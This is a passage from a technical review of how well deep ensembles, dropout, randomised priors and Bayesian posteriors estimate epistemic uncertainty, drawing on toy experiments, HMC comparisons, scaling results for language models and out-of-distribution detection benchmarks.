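In the first case, each network trains on many boxes, with some red tosses from a box as the input and the result of its blue toss as the label. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and with enough training every network outputs it. Disagreement is then 0, although the epistemic uncertainty is still 1 bit. In Young's experiment, the blue coin landed on its favoured side 90% of the time, so the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits. The disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits near the start of training to 0.0005 bits at the end.

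Young's claim that such a predictor passes every calibration test holds when each box supplies one blue toss. With two tosses per box, the paired-label test of Johnson and colleagues would expose the problem, because two tosses of the same blue coin agree much more often than a forecast of 0.5 implies.

Few practitioners train a deep ensemble on many data sets in this way. The second case, with one data set and more weights than examples, is closer to normal practice. Young analyses it for a linear model, and two weights are enough to show the result. Suppose the prediction is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with label 3. Training moves $w_1$ to 3 but never changes $w_2$, because $w_2$ has no effect on the prediction for that example. At the input (0, 1), each ensemble member therefore predicts its own starting value of $w_2$.

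If the starting weights have a standard deviation of $\alpha$, so do the predictions at (0, 1). The correct uncertainty depends instead on how much the true weight could plausibly vary, say with a standard deviation of $\tau$. The ensemble's variance is thus wrong by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{\tau}\right)^2 .$$

If the starting weights are around 0.1 and the true weights are around 1, the ensemble's variance is a hundredth of the correct value. Young proved the formula for any number of weights and confirmed it with ensembles of 256 linear models, where the typical error was about 2%.

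In a standard idealisation, a neural network has extremely wide hidden layers and, under suitable scaling, each weight changes so little during training that the network behaves like a linear model on a fixed set of features. Each network in an ensemble of this kind fits the training data, and away from that data it keeps whatever part of its random initial function the training data did not affect. Networks of practical size also learn new features as they train, so the linear model is at best a rough guide to them.

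Young's paper, a single-author preprint, concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure rather than epistemic uncertainty. This goes further than the linear result, because the factor $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ is the same for every input. In the example, the ensemble and the correct posterior are both certain at (1, 0) and uncertain at (0, 1), and they would rank all other inputs in the same order. A linear ensemble with the wrong scale would therefore have the same AUROC as the exact posterior, although the size of its disagreement would be meaningless.

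The result also assumes noise-free labels and training that runs to completion without weight decay. Weight decay would pull $w_2$ to zero in every member, and the ensemble would then agree at (0, 1) without justification. Many real ensembles use weight decay or stop training early, which puts them between these extremes.

### What ensembles do estimate

Jain and Bates, in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, take a more favourable view. They compare ensembles with a bootstrap, in which each network trains on a randomly reweighted copy of the data. The mutual information among bootstrapped models approaches the Bayesian value as the data grow, provided that the model family contains the truth and that the data determine its parameters. Under these conditions, epistemic uncertainty falls in proportion to $1/n$. For two classes it is approximately

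$$\frac{\text{variance of the predicted probability}}{2\,p\,(1-p)} ,$$

where $p$ is the true probability. A given variance thus counts for more when the outcome is nearly certain.

Bootstrapped networks differ because each has its own version of the data and its own random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Jain and Bates split the mutual information into a part due to the data and a part due to the seed. A deep ensemble trains every member on the same data, so it can capture only the seed part. Jain and Bates measured both parts on four tasks. The table gives the typical size of the data part and of a deep ensemble's disagreement, each as a fraction of the seed part. It also gives the rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and the seed part.

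| Task | Data part | Ensemble disagreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The part due to the random seed was larger every time, and deep ensembles reproduced it well. Jain and Bates infer that ensembles succeed because they capture most of an asymptotically correct estimate.

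However, the theorem requires that the data determine the parameters, in which case every seed would lead to essentially the same network and the seed part would be close to zero. In the measurements, the seed part dominates, so the networks are far from the conditions under which the bootstrap is known to be correct. Jain and Bates concede that the theorem's assumptions can be unrealistic for deep networks. They also made their measurements on ordinary test data, so their results don't establish what ensembles estimate far from the training set.

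There is no formal conflict with Young, because the theorem does not apply to the box example, where the data never determine which blue coin is present. The two papers also agree on one practical point. Jain and Bates suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more effectively than collecting more data, because most of the uncertainty they measured comes from the seeds. This is another case in which "reducible with more data" poorly describes what the standard measure captures.

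### Randomised priors

In the example with two weights, the ensemble's spread was wrong because the starting weights accidentally served as a prior. Osband and colleagues make the prior explicit by giving each member a second network whose weights stay fixed.

1. Set up a network with random starting weights.
2. Perturb the training data, for instance by adding noise to the labels or by resampling the examples.
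3. Draw a second network at random and freeze it. This is the member's prior function.
4. Train the first network so that the sum of the two networks fits the perturbed data.
5. Repeat for each member of the ensemble, and treat the spread of the sums as epistemic uncertainty.

Where there are data, the trainable network learns to cancel its frozen partner, so the members agree up to the noise. Elsewhere, training doesn't make it do so, and the differences among the frozen networks remain in the predictions. In the example, the frozen models' weights $w_2$ can have a standard deviation of $\tau$, while a penalty keeps the trainable $w_2$ at zero. The predictions at (0, 1) then have exactly the right spread, whatever the starting weights were.

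Osband and colleagues prove that the procedure produces exact posterior samples for linear models with normally distributed noise and weights, if the strength of the penalty matches the noise and the prior. Applying it to deep networks extrapolates from that case. They were interested in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. If the agent has never received a reward, an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, which gives the agent no reason to explore. The frozen networks keep some of the ensemble's predictions above zero in situations the agent has not yet tried.

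In Sedlmeier and colleagues' grid experiment, bootstrap ensembles were always more uncertain about the reversed task than about the familiar one, and adding frozen networks widened the difference. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) offers an alternative in which the user states a prior belief about the data instead of about the network's outputs.

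Someone still has to choose the scale of a randomised prior. In the linear case, doubling the scale of the frozen networks doubles the reported spread wherever the data do not constrain the prediction, and no amount of training data from elsewhere is enough to determine the right scale.

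## Controlled experiments with a known right answer

On ordinary data, nobody can check an estimate of epistemic uncertainty directly, because the true probabilities are unknown. Some researchers generate data for which they can calculate the correct uncertainty. Others use enough computation to closely approximate the exact Bayesian posterior of a small network. If neither is possible, researchers can change one factor, such as the number of training examples, and check whether the estimate moves in the expected direction.

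### A pendulum with known noise

Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, borrowed an experiment from introductory physics courses. The length $L$ of a pendulum and the time $T$ of one full swing determine the gravitational acceleration:

$$g = 4\pi^2 \frac{L}{T^2} .$$

They simulated pendulums under many values of $g$ and trained networks to predict $g$ from 13 measurements. These were the length, ten timings of the swing, and the mass and maximum angle, which do not affect the answer. The measured length had 2% noise, and the timings had an amount of noise $\nu$ that differed from pendulum to pendulum. The usual rules of error propagation then give the correct relative uncertainty in $g$:

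$$\sqrt{0.02^2 + \left(\frac{2\nu}{\sqrt{10}}\right)^2} .$$

It is about 2.1% for a pendulum with 1% timing noise and 6.6% for one with 10%.

The comparison covered a deep ensemble of ten networks, variational inference, and concrete dropout, which learns its own dropout rates. Each network also output an estimate of the noise. When the timing noise in the training data ranged from 1% to 5%, all three methods gave nearly the same relative uncertainty for every pendulum, and those uncertainties had a correlation of 0.08 or less with the correct values. With noise from 1% to 20%, the correlations rose to 0.84 for the ensemble, 0.82 for dropout and 0.72 for variational inference. Caldeira and Nord warn that a constant uncertainty can still produce a very good reliability diagram, so this failure would be easy to miss when the right answer is unknown.

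The test of epistemic uncertainty used pendulums outside the training range of 5 to 15 m/s² for $g$ and 0.2 to 0.8 m for length. Dropout's epistemic estimate stayed at zero for most inputs, however far outside the range they were. With 90,000 training examples and an easy task, the learned dropout rates had fallen below 0.0001 in every layer. At that rate, a network with 300 hidden units drops one about once in 33 passes, so ten passes usually give ten identical outputs. Defenders of dropout want the rate to fall as data accumulate, and the low rate was reasonable inside the training range. But the same rate applies to every input, so the uncertainty estimate also collapsed where there was no training data.

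The ensemble's uncertainty rose outside the training range, but not always by enough. When the true $g$ was above 15, every method predicted a value near the top of that range, never higher. If the true value is 20 and all ten networks predict about 15, the small spread in their predictions badly understates an error of 5.

The ensemble did much better when only the length, and not $g$, was outside the training range. Caldeira and Nord compared the actual coverage of the predicted intervals with the intended coverage at every level. The table gives the area between the actual and intended coverage curves, which is 0 for perfect calibration and 0.5 at worst.

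| Pendulum length | Ensemble | Concrete dropout | Variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.8 m (training range) | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.035 |
| 0.8–1.2 m | 0.017 | 0.07 | 0.026 |
| 1.2–1.6 m | 0.035 | 0.21 | 0.067 |

Dropout was the best calibrated method on familiar pendulums and by far the worst on unfamiliar ones, so anyone who chose a method by its calibration on ordinary test data would have picked dropout. Caldeira and Nord conclude that no method's epistemic estimates are quantitatively reliable far from the training data. Their evidence against the ensemble comes mainly from the test with high values of $g$.

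### Errors that all the networks share

The ensemble failed on high values of $g$ because its members made the same mistake. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) studied how much of a network's error an ensemble can detect. They generated data from a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is a lot. Because they knew the curve, they could draw as many fresh training sets as they wanted.

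1. Draw 20 training sets from the same distribution.
2. Train ten networks on each set, with different random seeds.
3. Measure the spread among networks that share a training set, and average it over the 20 sets. This is the variance due to the seed.
4. Average the ten networks for each set, and measure the spread among the 20 averages. This is the variance due to the data.

Any remaining difference between the average of all the networks and the true curve is bias.

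An ordinary ensemble of ten networks trained on the same data set captured only the variance due to the random seed, since only the seed differed between networks. The other methods that Jiménez and colleagues tried also underestimated the total variance, including bootstrapped ensembles, which train each network on a different resample of the data.

None of the methods captures bias, and bias also distorts the aleatoric estimate. Suppose a network predicts $\hat f$ where the true average is $f$ and the noise variance is $\sigma^2$. If the network also learns to output a noise variance, the value that fits the data best is

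$$\sigma^2 + (f - \hat f)^2 .$$

If the true curve is at 0.8 with no noise and every network predicts 0.3, the networks will estimate a noise variance of 0.25 and show no disagreement. Similarly, the ensemble smoothed over the oscillations on the left side of the generated curve and estimated high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, when the reverse was correct. A user who trusted this split would wrongly conclude that more data could not help on the left side, where it would help most.

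Hüllermeier and Waegeman were willing to neglect model uncertainty for neural networks because they can represent almost any function. Jiménez and colleagues agree that the networks are this flexible, but point out that limited data and regularization still keep training from finding the right function. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, on held-out data or with expert knowledge. Held-out data cannot provide that check for unfamiliar inputs, because there are usually no labels for them.

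### A nearly exact posterior

An ensemble might also fail because it approximates Bayesian inference poorly. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to sample the posterior of a 20-layer ResNet almost exactly. HMC treats the network's weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface that is lower where the weights are more plausible. If the particle slides for long enough, its recorded positions are draws from the posterior.

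For CIFAR-10, each draw took 70,248 steps, and each step processed the whole training set of about 41,000 images. The three runs together produced 720 usable draws and used as much computation as 60 million epochs (passes through the data) of normal training. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) still describes this as the largest experiment of its kind.

The table shows how often each method predicted the same class as HMC, along with its accuracy. The HMC row compares one HMC run with the other two combined. The stochastic sampler is related to HMC but uses small batches of data and needs less computation. The table shows the version that came closest to HMC.

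| Method | Match with HMC, clean (%) | Match with HMC, corrupted (%) | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 94.0 | 86.0 | 89.6 | 70.9 |
| Stochastic sampler | 92.7 | 80.9 | 89.6 | 76.4 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 91.5 | 79.3 | 88.5 | 77.0 |
| Variational inference | 88.8 | 75.5 | 86.5 | 75.4 |
| Single network | 85.5 | 72.0 | 83.4 | 71.0 |

Deep ensembles were closer to the posterior than variational inference was, even though many researchers regard only the latter as Bayesian. But all the approximations were further from HMC on corrupted images, where good uncertainty estimates would be most useful. HMC is also a less certain reference there, since separate runs agreed only 86% of the time. Izmailov and colleagues could not prove that HMC had converged, but they found no sign in its predictions that it hadn't.

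Surprisingly, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) was the least accurate method on corrupted images. The exact posterior is the correct inference from a particular prior, network and data set, but it can still predict poorly on new data. Concentrating the posterior more tightly around its most probable weights made the inference less faithful but the predictions considerably more robust to corruption.

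Better inference also did little to improve the detection of unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-100, AUROC was 0.857 for HMC and 0.853 for the ensemble. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, it was 0.881 for HMC and 0.853 for the ensemble. A specialised detector that measures distances between the network's internal representations scored 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and 0.991 on SVHN. On this evidence, even a perfect approximation to the posterior would not have closed most of the gap on SVHN. But Izmailov and colleagues used confidence as the score, so they did not test whether disagreement among the posterior draws would have done better.

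*Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results as the reference posterior to evaluate ensembles whose members also use dropout or similar randomness. These ensembles were closer to the posterior than ordinary ones in several settings. Being closer does not guarantee better predictions. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* found that once ensembles are large enough, ordinary ones generally match or outperform ensembles of Bayesian networks on familiar data.

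### Varying the network and the data

HMC takes far too much computation for most networks, so Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, checked whether disagreement changed in the expected direction instead of checking its exact values. They expected disagreement to fall as the training set grows and to rise with the number of weights, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They also expected it to be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

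The first experiment used an ensemble of ten ResNet-18s trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. Above about 1,000 training images, disagreement on test images fell as the training set grew. Below 1,000, disagreement rose as the training set grew, so the ensemble with the fewest images was more certain than one with several times as many. In this range, disagreement was also about the same for correct and incorrect answers, so it no longer helped identify errors. With large training sets, it was clearly higher for the images that the ensemble misclassified.

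Fellaji and Pennerath next varied network size and training set size together. Because the size of a ResNet is hard to change smoothly, they used dense networks with two hidden layers, either in ensembles of ten or with 30 passes of Monte Carlo dropout at a rate of 0.5. On handwritten digits (MNIST), disagreement fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks got wider. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was highest along a diagonal ridge, where network size and training set size increased together. Large networks with little data, which should have been the most uncertain, had very low disagreement. Fellaji and Pennerath call this region the "epistemic uncertainty hole". It appeared with both methods, and the larger networks were not less accurate.

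How well disagreement detected unfamiliar inputs depended on the data. For the digit networks, the unfamiliar inputs were pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and disagreement was higher for these at every network size, although in the ensembles the difference shrank as the networks grew. For the CIFAR-10 networks, they were house numbers, and AUROC fell below 0.5 in two regimes, which means that disagreement tended to be higher for the familiar images. One regime was the hole, with large networks and little data. The other was small networks with a lot of data, for which Fellaji and Pennerath had no explanation. Detection worked well for large networks with a lot of data, the combination practitioners usually aim for.

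These expectations are not equally sound. Theory predicts that disagreement falls in proportion to $1/n$ for large data sets, but it can rise at first. In one example where Young could compute the exact epistemic uncertainty, it rose until there were about 12 observations and then declined. The expectation about network size is weaker still, since extra weights add uncertainty only if they let the network represent more functions that are plausible under the prior.

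The design may also have confounded the amount of data with the amount of training. Fellaji and Pennerath trained the CIFAR-10 dense networks for 200 epochs regardless of training set size. With a fixed batch size, a network with a hundredth of the data would get about a hundredth of the weight updates. Networks that have barely started to learn may all give fairly even probabilities and so agree with one another. This could account for some of the low disagreement with little data, but not for the decline with width on MNIST. An AUROC below 0.5 is a failure under any of these explanations, because judging it doesn't require knowing how large the disagreement should be.

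### How averaging hides disagreement

Kirsch had noticed a similar effect in 2021 and offers an explanation that begins with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. If half of all trained networks give "cat" a probability of 0.9 for some image and the other half give it 0.1, the disagreement among many such networks is 0.53 bits. An ensemble of ensembles puts these networks into random groups and treats each group's average prediction as that of one member. In groups of two, many of the averages are 0.5, so the disagreement between groups is only 0.27 bits. It falls to 0.13 bits with groups of four and 0.04 bits with groups of twelve.

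As the groups grow, all their averages approach the same value, namely the average over every network that the training procedure could produce. The disagreement between groups must therefore vanish, for any input, however unfamiliar. The networks themselves have not changed, and total disagreement splits exactly into two parts:

$$I_{\text{all networks}} = I_{\text{between groups}} + I_{\text{within groups}} .$$

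In the example, the left side stays at 0.53 bits. With groups of twelve, about 0.49 of those bits are within the groups, so someone who sees only the group averages cannot detect them.

Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. (The paper's text describes them as Wide-ResNet-28-1s, but a figure caption says ResNet-50s.) He divided them in turn into groups of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them on house numbers became concentrated near zero and AUROC slowly declined. Kirsch says the decline looks modest but is as large as the difference between the best detectors and simple baselines. Part of it may come from estimating disagreement with fewer groups, since there are only two when each contains 12 networks. The same collapse occurred in groups of random forests, which average many decision trees, so it is not specific to neural networks.

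Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network acts like an ensemble internally, because each layer adds up signals from many units, much as an ensemble averages many predictions. If so, ten wide networks are effectively ten large groups of smaller networks, and the groups will agree even where their members do not. Kirsch also connects this with the theoretical limit of infinitely wide networks. In the standard form of that limit, however, each network keeps part of its random starting function, so the networks may still disagree.

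If the hypothesis is right, the hidden disagreement should be recoverable from one network. Kirsch tried this on a wide network trained on MNIST.

1. Freeze the weights of the trained network.
2. For each layer, learn ten masks, each of which keeps some rows and columns of the weight matrix and removes the rest. This gives ten smaller networks.
3. Choose the masks so that each small network still classifies the training images well, while the masks differ from one another as much as possible.
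4. Use the disagreement among the ten small networks as the epistemic estimate.

The extracted ensemble required only one trained network and had almost as much disagreement as ten separately trained networks of the same width. But those ten wide networks disagreed much less than narrow ones, so matching them does not restore the disagreement lost with greater width. The procedure also rewards differences among the masks, so some of the disagreement may come from the search and not from the original network. When Kirsch used total entropy as the score, the extracted ensemble was worse at detecting clothing than the single network it came from.

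Kirsch used a simpler method for large pretrained image classifiers. These networks compute features for many tiles of an image and average them before classifying. Without the averaging step, the network gives a separate prediction for each tile or group of tiles, and the spread among these predictions measures their disagreement. In a selective prediction test on new ImageNet photographs, this method improved the ranking of inputs for several ResNets, but calibration error was worse, and the best number of tiles varied with the model and the measure. Tiles can also disagree because the object is in one corner of the picture. Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising" and says they do not prove that internal averaging causes the collapse.

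### A smaller signal can rank inputs better

Kirsch also repeated Fellaji and Pennerath's MNIST experiment with ensembles of ten networks. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the widest had 128 times as many.

| Width | Accuracy (%) | Disagreement, digits | Disagreement, clothing | Difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.188 | 0.824 |
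| ×4 | 98.6 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.169 | 0.840 |
| ×32 | 98.7 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.099 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 98.5 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.848 |

From the narrowest to the widest networks, average disagreement fell by half on clothing and by three quarters on digits. The difference between the two averages also halved, but the ratio of clothing to digits rose from about 6 to about 11. AUROC, which depends on the order of the scores and not their size, rose slightly, from 0.824 to 0.848.

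The shrinkage therefore matters for some uses of the estimate and not others. It doesn't affect someone who sets a new threshold for each model, or who only needs to know which inputs are the most unusual. But a fixed threshold of 0.15 would flag a clothing image with average disagreement if the networks were narrow and miss it if they were wide. The shrinkage would also mislead anyone who read the disagreement as a measure of how much the networks have left to learn.

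As a detector, total entropy had a slightly higher AUROC than disagreement at every width in the table, going from 0.833 to 0.851. Its average difference between clothing and digits shrank as well.

Disagreement also depends on how confident the individual networks are. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) argues that some values of disagreement are impossible when the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions is low. As the networks become more confident, their disagreement therefore behaves more like a count of votes, as it does far from the training data.

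### From toy problems to larger models

Toy problems can show that a method fails even under simple conditions, but not how often it fails in practice. A test can move the pendulum a measured distance outside its training range along a few known axes. Photographs have no such axes, so success on pendulums doesn't establish that an ensemble will notice a new kind of object. Results also differed between MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the dense networks had the same design. None of these small networks started from a large pretrained model, whereas many current systems do.

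Low disagreement also occurs in ensembles of ordinary-sized networks. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined such ensembles for networks that process data made of linked points. Separately trained members made very similar predictions on every task. They still agreed under covariate shift, where their errors grew, and ensembling improved log loss by less than 3%. On PEMS, a set of traffic measurements, a Gaussian process with much higher epistemic uncertainty had a better log loss, which suggests that the ensemble's agreement was unjustified.

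The largest test so far uses language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared public models of many sizes, along with a family of small models that they trained themselves. Some of the models they compared differed only in their random seed, while others, such as the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, also differed in their training data. They measured disagreement by how much combining the models improves the loss:

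$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{a member's avoidable loss}} = \underbrace{\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{visible as disagreement}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{ens}} - E}_{\text{invisible}} .$$

Here $\bar L$ is the average log loss of the members, $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the loss of the ensemble, and $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly random. The invisible part is the error that remains after averaging, including the bias that Jiménez and colleagues describe.

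Disagreement shrank with model size here too, but slowly. It was proportional to $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ was between about 0.08 and 0.20, so a tenfold larger model had 17% to 37% less disagreement. The invisible loss shrank faster. For the Qwen models, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by 24% and the invisible loss by 47%. As models got larger, disagreement therefore made up a growing share of what they had left to learn.

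A decline in disagreement alone therefore does not show that an estimate has got worse. It has to be compared with the decline in actual error, which the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments did not measure in this way. The comparison for language models has a different weakness, because the visible share depends on $E$, which nobody knows exactly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues repeated the analysis over a range of plausible values of $E$, and found similar trends when they estimated the avoidable loss from a reference model instead.

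The ensemble members also disagreed more on specialised material, such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs, than on ordinary web text. Models that branched off from the same partly trained network disagreed less the later they branched, and so the more training they had in common. This is a problem for ensembles that save compute by combining several fine-tuned versions of one large model, because those versions share nearly all of their training and are likely to share that model's mistakes.

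## Benchmark results on detecting unfamiliar images

Most benchmarks measure only how well an uncertainty score ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones, whatever its size. They do so in four steps.

1. Train a classifier on one collection of images.
2. Take test images from the same collection and mix in images from another one, whose classes the classifier never learned.
3. Compute an uncertainty score for every image.
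4. Report the AUROC.

### Digits and letters

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ran an early version of this test. They trained small networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST, tested them on images of letters in the same format, and compared histograms of total entropy rather than computing an AUROC. Entropy on digits was low with both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. On letters, the ensemble's entropy rose quickly as they added networks, while dropout's rose much more slowly as they added passes. Dropout's histogram also kept a peak near zero, which means it classified some letters as digits with near certainty. The pattern was the same when they trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10.

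These confident errors would matter in practice. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mixed digits with letters and kept only the predictions above a confidence threshold. Dropout's accuracy was low even at high thresholds, while the ensemble's was much higher.

Adding networks to an ensemble leaves the average entropy of its members about the same, so the rise in total entropy with ensemble size must come from disagreement between the networks, even though total entropy does not measure disagreement alone. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also examined disagreement directly and found that the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

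Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) disputed the verdict on dropout, arguing that its uncertainty is merely miscalibrated and that temperature scaling makes it a robust detector. They measured the average entropy of a batch of images as the share of unfamiliar ones grew. Before recalibration, the average hardly rose once more than half of the batch was unfamiliar. But, as with Rahaman and Thiery's recalibrated ensemble, a larger difference between averages does not show a better ranking of individual images, which a detector needs if it has to judge one image at a time.

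### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Hofman and colleagues compared more than twenty methods under one protocol. They used ResNet-50s for ImageNet and ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10, ran each method three times, and cut the larger of the familiar and unfamiliar test sets so that half the images were unfamiliar. The ensembles had ten networks, and dropout used 100 passes at a rate of 0.5. Both used disagreement as the score. The table gives the average AUROC. For CIFAR-10, the near OOD images come from CIFAR-100, and the far OOD images show digits, house numbers, textures and places.

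| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

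Dropout was no better than a single network on ImageNet and worse on CIFAR-10, despite needing a hundred passes. The ensemble clearly beat the single network on ImageNet's far OOD images, by 0.041, but led by only 0.006 on the near ones. On CIFAR-10, its lead was clearer on the near images than on the far ones, where it was about as large as the variation among the single network's three runs.

The ImageNet figures may understate what ensembles can do. All ten networks started from the same pretrained weights, so they differed only through the randomness of further training. Separate training can matter a lot. On CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues also tested an ensemble that needed less compute because its members shared every layer except the last. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

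Temperature scaling raised the single network's AUROC on far OOD images by 0.024 for ImageNet and 0.007 for CIFAR-10. This gives Laves and colleagues some support, although Hofman and colleagues applied it to an ordinary network, not one using dropout.

The labels "near" and "far" are a poor guide to difficulty here. The ImageNet ensemble's AUROC was 0.717 on SSB-hard and 0.849 on NINCO, the two near OOD sets, and 0.825 on Textures and 0.815 on iNaturalist, the two far ones. The near average therefore combines the hardest of the four sets with the easiest.

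### The same networks with a different score

The credal wrapper in the last row of the table uses the same ten networks as the deep ensemble. It finds the lowest and highest probability that any network gives each class and forms the set of all distributions within those bounds. Its epistemic score is the highest entropy in this set minus the lowest.

Suppose that nine of ten networks give "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the tenth gives it 0.5. Disagreement is only about 0.15 bits, because the tenth network counts for just a tenth of the average. The credal score is 0.92 bits, the difference between the entropy at the lower bound of 0.5 (1 bit) and at the upper bound of 0.99 (0.08 bits). The two scores therefore rank images differently, and the credal score, which gives more weight to a single outlying network, did better on these benchmarks. It might not do better with very large ensembles,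 since one badly trained network could set the bounds for every image.

Hofman and colleagues also replaced the entropy formula with two others of the same form. One measures uncertainty by the chance that the most likely class is wrong. Its epistemic part is zero whenever all the members choose the same class, even if their probabilities are far apart. Switching from entropy to this formula lowered the CIFAR-10 ensemble's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.901 to 0.799. The other formula, based on the Brier score, gave 0.893. The choice of score can therefore matter more than the choice between an ensemble and a single network.

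### Abstaining and choosing data to label

To test selective prediction, Hofman and colleagues ranked the familiar ImageNet images by total uncertainty, let each model abstain on a growing share of them, and averaged its accuracy on the rest. The single network averaged 0.927, and only six of the other 23 methods exceeded it. The deep ensemble scored highest at 0.935, while dropout scored 0.921. An ensemble's advantage here comes partly from more accurate predictions, which raise its average even without better uncertainty estimates.

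Temperature scaling improved the detection of unfamiliar images but lowered the average on the other task from 0.927 to 0.914. With 1,000 classes, changing the temperature can reorder many inputs, and the new order helped only with detection.

The results on active learning, or choosing which inputs to label, were less favourable to epistemic uncertainty. On one artificial data set with five classes, choosing inputs by the ensemble's disagreement gave an average accuracy of 0.783 over the course of labelling, compared with 0.857 for total entropy and 0.875 for a single network trained on randomly chosen inputs. On CIFAR-10, disagreement and total entropy both gave 0.843, and the ensemble's advantage came mostly from being a stronger predictor. In principle, disagreement should be the best guide because it excludes noise. Hofman and colleagues suggest that noise is high near the boundaries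 between classes, where labels are useful. They add that the problem may be the estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the principle.

### Would one larger network do as well?

If ensembles help because they predict better, a single network with equally good predictions might give the same benefit. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this with ten types of ensemble on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They measured disagreement by variance. If uncertainty is $U(p) = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, then

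$$\underbrace{U(\bar p)}_{\text{ensemble}} = \underbrace{\text{variance among members}}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } U(p_m)}_{\text{single-network uncertainty}} .$$

As expected, disagreement was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones, but so was single-network uncertainty. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and shifted images that had the same single-network uncertainty. Disagreement should still have been higher on the shifted images if it provided a separate warning, but it was nearly identical. Any differences were a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

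Disagreement between networks, measured as the variance of their predictions, equals the improvement in Brier score from averaging those predictions. Suppose two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the image shows a cat. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while their averaged prediction of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. The improvement of 0.04 equals the variance of the two predictions, and it would be the same if the image showed a dog.

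An ensemble and a single larger network improved on much the same images. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider ResNet that had the same Brier score, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same classes. For each image, they computed how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The correlation between the two sets of improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as between two ensembles of equal quality.

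Abe and colleagues plotted performance on shifted images against performance on familiar ones for 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks, so an ensemble did no better on shifted images than a single network with the same score on familiar images. This held for accuracy, log loss and the Brier score, and for Monte Carlo dropout as well as ordinary ensembles.

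Ovadia and colleagues had found that doubling the filters of a plain network did not improve its calibration under corruption. This is compatible with Abe and colleagues' result, because they compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well, and adding parameters does not necessarily produce such a network. They concede that training one isn't always straightforward, and they still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model.

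All of their shifted images belonged to classes the networks had learned, so their result covers blurred or differently collected photographs of cats, but not a lorry shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The benchmark of Hofman and colleagues does use new classes, but it compares an ensemble of ten ResNet-50s with one ResNet-50, not with a larger network as accurate as the ensemble. Neither study shows whether such a network would detect new classes as well as an ensemble does.

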